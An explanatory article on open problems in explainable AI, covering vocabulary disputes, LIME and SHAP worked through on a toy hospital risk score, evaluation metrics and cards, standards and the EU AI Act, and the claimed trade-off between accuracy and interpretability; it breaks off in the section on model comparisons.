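# Open problems of explainable AI: vocabulary, performance, evaluation, security and generalisation

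## What explainable AI does and which problems its surveys list

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for showing people why a model gives its outputs. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the interest in such explanations to early work on expert systems and credit deep learning with making XAI a thriving research area. Today, a bank that refuses a loan may have to give the applicant a reason by law, as it does under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A doctor wants to know the basis for a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, and a developer wants to check whether a model relies on the wrong information. Saeed and Omlin consider explanations unnecessary where errors do little harm, or where people already trust the model after long testing, as with sorting mail by postal code.

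Explanations are also produced by software, though, and can be wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by 19 researchers, describes an especially bad case, in which a system gives wrong advice and a persuasive explanation convinces the user that the advice is right. Anyone who receives an explanation therefore has to decide whether to rely on it, and researchers have not settled how to decide.

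### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A model is a black box if inspecting it does not show people how it turns inputs into outputs. This can be true even for people with full access to the model. Engineers can read every parameter of a neural network they trained themselves, but when there are millions of parameters, they learn almost nothing from them about why the network rejected a particular applicant.

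An alternative is to build an interpretable model, whose decision rule people can follow directly. Zhang, Al Hamadi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security*, give decision trees and sparse linear models (weighted sums of a few features) as examples. The model must also be small enough to follow. Hussain, Hussain and Hossain (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that a person with no mathematical background can work through a small decision tree by hand, but not a large one.

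The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's behaviour. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. An interpretable model's decision rule is itself the explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match what the model computes. Researchers call the degree of match its faithfulness.

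Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a single patient's score, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Hussain and colleagues warn that an explanation can be accurate locally and still not hold globally.

A toy example makes these ideas concrete. Suppose a hospital computes a risk score as

risk = 0.02 × age + 0.01 × systolic blood pressure,

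where systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. The formula is an interpretable model, and it is also its own global explanation: each extra year adds 0.02 and each extra point of pressure adds 0.01. A patient aged 60 with a pressure of 150 scores 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7. Nobody needs a post-hoc method here, which is exactly why the example is useful. One can work out by hand what each method would report and compare it with the formula.

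### How the main methods work

The most common kind of post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the model's output. LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, gives the copies nearest the original the most weight, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. For the hospital score, such a fit returns the weights 0.02 and 0.01 because the score is linear everywhere. A real black box is nonlinear, so the coefficients hold only near the chosen input and depend on what distance counts as near. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise LIME for making the user choose that distance without specifying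 which aspect of the explanation it controls.

SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. The calculation starts from a baseline, the reference value against which it measures a feature's contribution, and then switches the features one by one to the patient's own values. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when that feature switches, taken over all possible orders. In symbols, with *n* features in a set *N*,

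$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the reference population. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

For the hospital patient, let the population means be 50 for age and 130 for pressure. The baseline score is then 0.02 × 50 + 0.01 × 130 = 2.3. Switch age first and the score goes from 2.3 to 2.5; switch pressure next and it goes from 2.5 to 2.7. In the opposite order pressure takes the score from 2.3 to 2.5 and age takes it from 2.5 to 2.7. Each feature adds 0.20 in both orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.20, and together they account for the whole gap of 0.40 between this patient and the average. Order never matters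 in a linear model like this one, and the long formula shrinks to weight × (value − mean):

- age: 0.02 × (60 − 50) = 0.20
- pressure: 0.01 × (150 − 130) = 0.20

LIME's coefficients make age look twice as important as pressure, while the Shapley values make them equal. Both are correct, because a coefficient describes how one more unit would change the score, and a Shapley value describes how far this patient's reading moved the score from the average. A different reference population would therefore give different Shapley values for the same patient and model. A reader who is told only that "age and pressure mattered equally" cannot tell which of the two was measured.

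The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Two features make four possible subsets and thirty make more than a billion, so SHAP methods estimate the values. Saeed and Omlin note that correlated features can make an explanation misleading, because changing one while leaving the other alone can produce cases unlike any in the data.

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. Some methods compute how strongly the model's score for a class would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others cover or alter patches of the picture and record how far the score falls. Saliency maps have exposed real errors, such as a classifier described by Longo and colleagues that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse photographs. The map highlighted the watermark instead of the animal. In another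 of their examples, the map highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom the model has labelled "young adult", but the viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to white teeth or to a smile.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, instead of giving scores. Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose score exceeds 2.6. The patient at 2.7 would not be flagged if their pressure were 140, or if their age were 55. Both statements are true of the model, but only the first is useful to the patient, who cannot change their age. Methods that search for counterfactuals therefore need a rule about which features a person can change.

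### What the surveys list as unsolved

Review articles have collected the weaknesses of these methods for years, and their lists overlap without matching.

Hussain and colleagues, who write as engineers and use the self-driving car as their main example, name five open challenges. Explanations depend heavily on the domain they were built for (generalisation). A passenger and a developer need different levels of explanation from the same car (adaptation). Researchers have done little work on how adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to mislead a model, affect explanations (security). The social and legal side needs work (responsible AI), and explanation features may add computing overhead or reduce accuracy (performance). Minh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, name four challenges in their abstract: the trade-off between performance and explainability,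 evaluation methods, security, and policy. Zhang and colleagues list almost the same four for cyber security a year later, with legal and privacy issues in place of policy.

Saeed and Omlin compiled their list more systematically. They searched eight databases up to February 2021, selected 58 papers, most of them surveys, and sorted the problems these papers raise into 39 entries. By far the most common entry, raised by 23 of the 58 papers, is a call for "more formalism", which covers agreed definitions and rigorous evaluation. Five papers raise the trade-off with performance, four raise security and two raise privacy. These counts show what reviewers were writing about, but they are weak evidence of how serious a problem is. For instance, 26 of the 58 papers date from before 2020, the year Slack and colleagues published their attack on LIME and SHAP.

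The manifesto by Longo and colleagues is the broadest of the lists, with 27 problems in nine categories. Some of these problems hardly appear in the 2021 surveys, such as explanations for large language models and the imbalance of power between companies and the people their systems assess. The manifesto has no separate heading for accuracy and mentions only in passing that some scholars think black-box models barely outperform simpler ones.

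Most of the technical complaints in the four general surveys fall under five headings: vocabulary, performance, evaluation, security and generalisation. None of the surveys divides the field in quite this way.

| Problem | Hussain and colleagues | Minh and colleagues | Saeed and Omlin | Longo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | no heading | not named | yes, under formalism | yes |
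| Performance | yes | yes | yes | no heading |
| Evaluation | no heading | yes | yes, under formalism | yes |
| Security | yes | yes | yes | yes, as abuse of explanations |
| Generalisation | yes, across domains and users | not named | partly, under data quality | partly, under user studies and domains |

Security appears on all four lists, and evaluation on all but the engineers'. Narrower reviews also treat evaluation as a problem. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2020 survey by Das and Rad, says that the evaluation of explanations is still immature. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) attributes much of the difficulty to a lack of ground truth, meaning a known right answer against which to score an explanation. Hussain and colleagues give vocabulary no heading, but they remark that the literature defines "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting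 ways, and then decide to use the two words interchangeably.

The surveys agree least about generalisation, because they use the idea for different things. Hussain and colleagues mean that explanation methods do not carry over from one domain or group of users to another. Longo and colleagues worry that participants in user studies do not represent the wider population. Saeed and Omlin give the example of a lung-cancer model built on data from Americans, which may misjudge the risk of someone living in Delhi's polluted air. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Saeed and Omlin add that poor data also degrades explanations.

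These lists are also not independent. Hussain et al. and Minh et al. both cite a large 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta et al., and two of its authors, Del Ser and Herrera, also signed the manifesto. Some of the agreement is probably the same people's view counted more than once.

### Evidence that the problems persist

Moshkovitz and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, present two studies that suggest the lists from 2021 and 2023 are still current. They argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve.

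For the first study they gathered papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the set to 2023–2024, although their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025. They screened abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the papers mainly about explaining models, and ended up with 617. The language model then answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its reading:

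- 77% propose a new method as their main contribution
- 11% formally define what explainability or interpretability means
- 56% claim to test faithfulness
- 11% claim to run a study with human users

The figures describe what papers claim, so a paper that reports a worthless faithfulness test counts the same as one that reports a good test, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the language model by answering only 25 randomly chosen questions by hand. They agreed with it on 88%, which for such a small sample is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Half of the 617 papers are mainly about interpretable models, which have less need of a faithfulness test, so the 56% may well understate how often people who propose post-hoc methods claim to run one. The study also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more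 common. A smaller check on 2025 papers from a computer-vision and a language-processing conference found user studies in about 19% of them and formal definitions in hardly any.

None of this seems enough to overturn the main contrast, because misreadings at that rate cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 77% and 11%.

In the second study, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people who use the methods. They excluded nine who had worked only with interpretable models and analysed the other 34, each of whom described a recent project. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because the results matched their expectations. When choosing a method, 18 based their choice on ease of implementation or good documentation, and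 only 10 on rigorous research behind the method.

With only 34 respondents, each person accounts for about three percentage points. Of the 34, 24 were academics and six worked in industry, so the results are weak evidence about practice in hospitals or banks. Still, academics should find it easier than most people to check an explanation, so the 44.1% is not reassuring.

Twenty-six of the same 34 people said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Explanations may be useful even when nobody verifies them, or people who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one may be poor judges of whether it helped. The survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and they cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanation tools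 they misunderstood.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also respond to two possible objections to their thesis. The first is that many current methods are so broken that building theory on them would be a waste, and researchers should discard them and try new ones. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. The second is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They agree that such methods are faster but argue that they lead to dead ends. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research that studies the inner workings of models mainly for scientific understanding.

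The objection with the most historical support is that deep learning developed through trial and error, with theory lagging behind, so explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had shared benchmarks, on which researchers could measure whether a new idea improved predictions. They argue that explainability has no such clear signal, so more methods will mostly add to the confusion. Their answer depends on that premise, and there are candidates for such a signal. Longo and colleagues cite Quantus, a software framework with more than 30 metrics for explanations, and CLEVR-XAI, a dataset that comes with ground truth. But different tests of faithfulness measure different things, and the same method can pass some and fail others.

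## Agreeing on what the words mean

Two people can disagree about whether an explanation is right simply because they interpret its claim differently. Anyone who commissions or judges an explanation therefore has to start by stating that claim. The field's vocabulary is little help, because researchers use its basic words in conflicting ways.

Suppose a bank asks suppliers for "an explainable credit model" without defining "explainable". One supplier offers a short scorecard that a clerk can add up by hand. Another offers a neural network with a SHAP report for every decision. Both can cite published definitions under which their product qualifies.

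### Explainability and interpretability

Hussain and colleagues distinguish explainability, an active feature of a model through which one can clearly describe its processes, from interpretability, a passive feature that lets users make sense of the model. Transparency covers models that people can understand without any added component. They then merge explainability and interpretability, following Tjoa and Guan's medical review, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019).

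Tjoa and Guan define interpretability research broadly. They include work that tries to explain an algorithm's decisions, uncover patterns in its inner mechanism, or present the system with coherent mathematics. They also include "even loose attempts to raise the credibility of machine algorithms". This breadth suits a survey, which should not miss relevant work, but a bank that used the definition to choose software could end up with a product that offers reassurance and little explanation.

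Moshkovitz and colleagues keep the words apart. They use "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly. The bank's two offers would get different labels from each group:

| Source | Scorecard | Neural network with SHAP report |
|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues, before they merge the terms | transparent | explainable, if the report makes the model's workings clear |
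| Tjoa and Guan | interpretable and explainable | interpretable and explainable |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | interpretable | not interpretable, but has a post-hoc explanation |

The dispute goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), which observed that many researchers called their models interpretable without arguing for it. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and the literature pointed to the latter. Some researchers wanted interpretability so that people would trust a model, others to find causes, check for fairness, or learn whether a model would still work when conditions changed. These aims can call for different things. For instance, if trust only means confidence that a model predicts well, good accuracy figures are enough without interpretability.

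Lipton also separated post-hoc explanations from transparency, and split transparency into three properties:

- simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time
- decomposability: every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning
- algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution

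The hospital formula from the previous section, 0.02 × age + 0.01 × systolic pressure, is simulatable and decomposable. It would no longer be simulatable with 5,000 terms, because nobody could work through it, or decomposable with anonymous codes as inputs, because nobody could say what the weights mean. It would still be linear in both cases, which is why Lipton rejects the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than deep neural networks. Even weights that look readable can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

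Lipton's terms have also changed in meaning. Hussain and colleagues list the same three levels, but define algorithmic transparency as how well a user understands the output a model gives for a set of inputs. Their definition concerns the finished model, whereas Lipton's concerns how it was trained.

Lipton advised that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a formal definition in 11% of recent papers, which suggests that few researchers have followed this advice. They describe gaps at three levels. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation, or on how to define particular types of explanation. "Concept-based" methods, for example, leave "concept" undefined. Many methods, including LIME, also have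 settings with no stated meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a better example, because "the smallest change that alters the output" is a precise objective that others can test.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, who named 40 different methods. Feature attribution alone accounted for 24 mentions, covering 16 methods. The researchers acknowledge that some of this variety may reflect different tasks, but eight of the 34 respondents said they had not known which method to choose.

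### Four meanings of "the model relied on age"

Imagine that the hospital tells its 60-year-old patient that "the model relied on age". The sentence could mean any of these:

- The formula contains age.
- Changing age changes the output.
- Age is statistically associated with the outcome, meaning what later happens to patients.
- Age causes the outcome.

Someone can check that the formula contains age just by reading it, or by reading the list of inputs if the model is a black box. This establishes very little, because a formula with the term 0 × age contains age but gives the same score to patients of every age.

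To check that changing age changes the output, someone has to run the model twice, changing only the age. Lowering the patient's age from 60 to 50 lowers the score from 2.7 to 2.5, so the claim is true of the score. But the hospital flags scores above 2.6, and lowering the age to 58 would give 2.66, which is still flagged. The claim therefore has to specify which output and how large a change in age. The test can also miss a real dependence on age. Suppose another model flags anyone who is over 55 or retired. Changing only the age of a retired 60-year-old doesn't remove the flag, because retirement is enough to trigger it, even though the patient also met the age condition.

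An association between age and the outcome is a fact about patients, so we can check for it using records of their ages and outcomes, without a model. If older patients fall ill more often, the association exists even if the hospital's model never receives their ages.

Causation is the hardest to establish. Researchers could run a trial that lowers blood pressure in some patients and then compare the groups. Nobody can assign ages at random, so a causal claim about age has to rest on observational data and assumptions about what else differs between old and young patients. Lipton warns that an unobserved factor may cause both of the things a model has learned to associate.

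Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which confusing these claims could have led to deaths. A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma was associated with fewer deaths in the data, presumably because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the risk" therefore correctly described both the model's output and an association in the data. Treating it as a causal claim would have been dangerous, because a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

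LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all provide evidence about how the output depends on the inputs. In *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, a short review from the bank J.P. Morgan, Chen and Storchan (2021) sort them by the kind of "if" sentence they support. LIME and SHAP support sentences like "if the applicant doesn't have enough income, she won't get the loan". Some counterfactual methods support "if the applicant increased her income, she would get the loan". Both sentences describe the lender's model, but people tend to read them as claims about cause and effect in the world. Chen and Storchan cite Kumar and colleagues, who argue that explanations based on Shapley values don't provide the causal information people want. Similarly, if the hospital patient learns that a pressure of 140 would have avoided the flag, she knows where the threshold lies, but not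 whether a drug that lowers blood pressure would prevent illness.

### The same confusion in evaluation metrics

Metrics for the quality of an explanation don't settle such questions, because their names are inconsistent too. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation metrics from 2021 to 2025. One of them, by Pawlicki and colleagues, identified close to a hundred metrics. Several papers used the same name for different measurements, and papers that measured the same property gave it different names.

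An explanation can have high "fidelity" in one sense of the word and low fidelity in another. Chen and Storchan use the term for how accurately the simple model built by an explanation method approximates the black box. Gipiškis and Kurasova, in an example discussed below, treat it as a synonym for faithfulness and measure it by whether the model depends on the features that the explanation ranks highest. Suppose the hospital's records hold both age and year of birth, and its model uses only age. An explanation method could fit a substitute formula that uses year of birth and reproduces every score, which would give it perfect fidelity in Chen and Storchan's sense. But the explanation would fail Gipiškis and Kurasova's test, because deleting year of birth from the records would not change the model's output.

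Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that everyone who publishes a new metric should fill in a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card. They modelled it on model cards and datasheets, which document AI models and datasets. As an example, they fill one in for deletion AUC, a metric from a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko.

Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of a model's confidence as features are removed from the input one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. If the confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.4 to 0.1 as two features are removed, the area, scaled to a width of one, is 0.45. If another explanation ranks the same two features in the opposite order and the confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.1, the area is 0.65. The first explanation is better on this metric because it ranked the more important feature first.

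The card has twelve fields:

| Field | What the metric's authors should state | Entry for deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Metric name | a unique, descriptive name | deletion area under the curve |
| Target properties | what it measures, with references to definitions | faithfulness or fidelity: whether the model needs the top-ranked features to stay confident |
| Grounding level | automated test, user study, or experts in real use | automated test |
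| Evaluation context | type of model and data, local or global explanations | local attributions for images and text; the model must output probabilities or similar scores |
| Assumptions | everything the metric takes for granted | removing important features lowers confidence; the replacement values do not break the model |
| Implementation | whether code exists, and where | yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | tests of sensitivity and stability, correlation with related metrics | results depend strongly on the replacement values |
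| Gaming risk | how a method could score well without explaining better | by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure cases | when results mislead | correlated features, since the model can fall back on one that remains |
| Relationship to other metrics | known agreements and disagreements | often paired with insertion AUC, which adds features instead |
| Disagreement handling | which property takes priority, and why | deletion over insertion when an audit must find the features a model needs |
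| Limitations | where not to use the metric | may measure how well the model copes with missing data; not for use alone |

The grounding level is a quick and valuable check for anyone judging an explanation. Deletion AUC, for example, involves no people, so a good score is not evidence that a doctor would understand the explanation. The gaming field is also useful because few people who publish a metric describe how to cheat on it.

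The example also shows that none of the form's twelve fields covers the metric's formula or whether larger numbers are better. The example's entry on gaming describes a method that gets a "high" score by making the model's confidence drop. But when confidence drops quickly, the area under its curve is small, so Gipiškis and Kurasova probably mean "good" by "high". Without the missing information, two laboratories could fill in identical cards and rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

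Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge a larger limit: the card cannot show whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. They suggest that conferences could add the card to their reproducibility checklists, starting with workshops, and that language models could draft the factual fields while authors write the ones that need judgement. The card is so far a proposal with one worked example, and they did not test whether filling it in improves how researchers report their metrics.

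### Standards and the EU AI Act

Standards bodies have tried to settle the vocabulary for everyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, after a public workshop and a comment period. The principles are:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
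- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues separate these principles, which makes it possible to say that a system gives explanations but that they are wrong. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a loan rejection can be correct or incorrect regardless of whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached it. The principles can also conflict, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but mean nothing to the applicant.

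In September 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC issued a technical specification, TS 6254, which defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). They acknowledge that some people call this interpretability, and decline to distinguish the two terms.

Some of their definitions clear up ambiguities. For example, they split "black box" into a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box, which is not inherently interpretable. A simple scorecard on a bank's private server is closed to customers but not opaque, so publishing it would let them see how it works. A large neural network remains opaque even when anyone can download its parameters.

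Other definitions could create new confusion. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines "outcome" as an option that the system considers when it makes a decision, and "cause" as any circumstance that can lead to a decision. In a hospital, "age causes the outcome" would normally be a statement about illness, but an engineer who follows TS 6254 could read it as a statement about the software.

The ISO/IEC definition of "explanation" also allows explanations that do not match the model. An explanation may give a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a justification, which is enough information to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. ISO/IEC add that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A supplier could therefore meet this definition and still fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

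In the European Union the wording has legal consequences. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives individuals the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

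A SHAP report alone would not meet that demand, because it does not show whether the model's score decided the case or an employee only glanced at it. The article also does not specify how closely an account of the "main elements" must match the model's computation.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 13 is postponed to the same dates, but it is unclear whether Article 86 is too. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that only particular obligations and categories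 of system have more time. Article 86 is outside the chapter that sets requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies, but it covers only the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, whose rules the EU postponed.

### One vocabulary or several

Herrera (2024), in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field needs a single definition of explainable AI. Without one, Herrera says, researchers cannot build standard metrics or compare methods, and their efforts become fragmented. Herrera proposes the definition from a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta, Herrera and others: given an audience, an explainable AI "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

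This definition is a compromise because it fixes the wording but leaves the audience to be specified each time. Herrera points out that a programmer, a doctor and a patient do not mean the same thing by understanding a system. The definition's weakness is that it does not explicitly require explanations to be true. A fluent but false explanation could make a model's functioning seem clear and easy to understand, and an audience without access to the model could not tell that it was false.

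Chen and Storchan instead want each user to state their purpose and then choose a technique that fits it, because debugging a model, checking it for bias and advising a rejected applicant each have their own specialised methods. Freiesleben and König, whose 2023 critique of the field Herrera summarises, give an example that applies to the hospital patient. A counterfactual explanation meant to help someone get a better result next time should leave out unchangeable features such as age, but one meant to help them contest the decision should include age, since it may be the grounds for complaint.

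There is a strong case for varying definitions according to what people need to know, but a much weaker one for varying them on what is true of a model. With pressure held at 150, lowering the age input from 60 to 50 lowers the hospital score from 2.7 to 2.5, whoever is reading. That sentence is suitable for a developer. A patient might prefer "your score is above average partly because you are older than our average patient", which is simpler and still true of the model. "Your age puts you at risk" is even simpler, but it is a claim about the patient's health, which the hospital would need medical evidence to support.

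## Whether explainability costs accuracy or computing time

A bank that uses an interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanations, but its decisions may be less accurate. If it keeps a black box instead, each explanation takes computing time. Surveys call both "performance" problems, although they result from opposite choices.

### The claimed trade-off and Rudin's reply

The argument for a trade-off is that people can only follow fairly simple models, and a model without that restriction can fit patterns that a simple one misses. Babic and Cohen (2023), in the Minnesota Law Review, accept that choosing an interpretable model will sometimes mean choosing a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere. They don't recommend post-hoc explanations as a way to avoid the trade-off, and call them "fool's gold". Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes the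 trade-off as frequent, particularly with neural networks. Saeed and Omlin relay a narrower claim, that complex models are more accurate when the true relationship is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. On such data, Rudin says, simple classifiers often do about as well as neural networks. Rudin also criticises a diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The diagram's axes have no units, and it was not plotted from data.

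Rudin supports the argument with examples. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by studying its models to find and correct errors in the data. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black-box model and explain it, but interpretable models predicted defaults equally well.

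The third case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of a three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A test on clean data would therefore overstate how well such a tool performs in a courthouse.

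These cases refute the claim that a black box always predicts better, but they don't show how often it does. Rudin chose them, and helped to build the additive model that won a prize in the FICO contest. COMPAS is also a poor example of complex machine learning. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

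Very different models often predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

$$R = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* measures a model's error, *f*\* is the best model and ε is the margin.

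Suppose the hospital's best model, a neural network, misclassifies 10.0% of patients and the margin is one percentage point. A large collection of decision trees with an error rate of 10.3% and a three-line score with an error rate of 10.9% also belong to the set. On 1,000 test patients, the trees and the score differ by six errors, which could easily be due to chance.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. If each model is a point in space, with models that give similar outputs close together, a large Rashomon set can contain whole balls of neighbouring models. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so a big enough ball probably contains a simple function. A tiny set may contain none.

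*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise in the data favours simpler models. When outcomes are partly random, complex models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, which pushes analysts towards simpler classes of model. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is also close to optimal. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses this share, called the Rashomon ratio, as a measure. The 2023 paper computed the ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

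A high ratio does not prove that the best simple model matches the best black box, though, because the models in a class can all be equally mediocre. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that most real tabular datasets seem to allow many good models, but concedes that it is easy to construct problems where almost none exist. Treating models within a one-point margin as equally good also means accepting a loss of up to one point.

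The effect also matters for explanations. *Can we Agree?* notes that near-optimal models may base their predictions on different features. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, and each explanation could be faithful to the model behind it.

### Additive models and how to check one

The interpretable models that come closest to black boxes on tables are generalised additive models. An additive model gives each feature a curve, called a shape function, instead of a linear model's fixed weight, and adds up the results:

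$$\text{score} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_i)$$

where *c* is a constant and *s*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the height of feature *i*'s curve at the value *x*ᵢ.

According to a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these curves can take any shape. The hospital's age curve could stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply, which a single weight cannot represent. Explainable boosting machines, a popular modern version, build the curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of features.

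To check an additive model, a doctor plots the curve for each feature and looks for sudden jumps, stretches based on only a handful of patients, and anything else that contradicts medical knowledge. If risk falls once blood pressure passes 180, staff may have treated those patients immediately. To get the model's exact score for one patient, the doctor reads one value from each curve and adds them up. A curve can still mislead about the world, for instance when a feature improves predictions only by cancelling noise in another feature.

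The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk shows the value of this check. In the 1990s, the project's neural network predicted deaths better than its other models. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned the asthma pattern, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records. Experts could see the asthma term and remove or correct it without changing the rest of the model.

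### What the comparisons found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data, which does not rule out a small average loss of accuracy.

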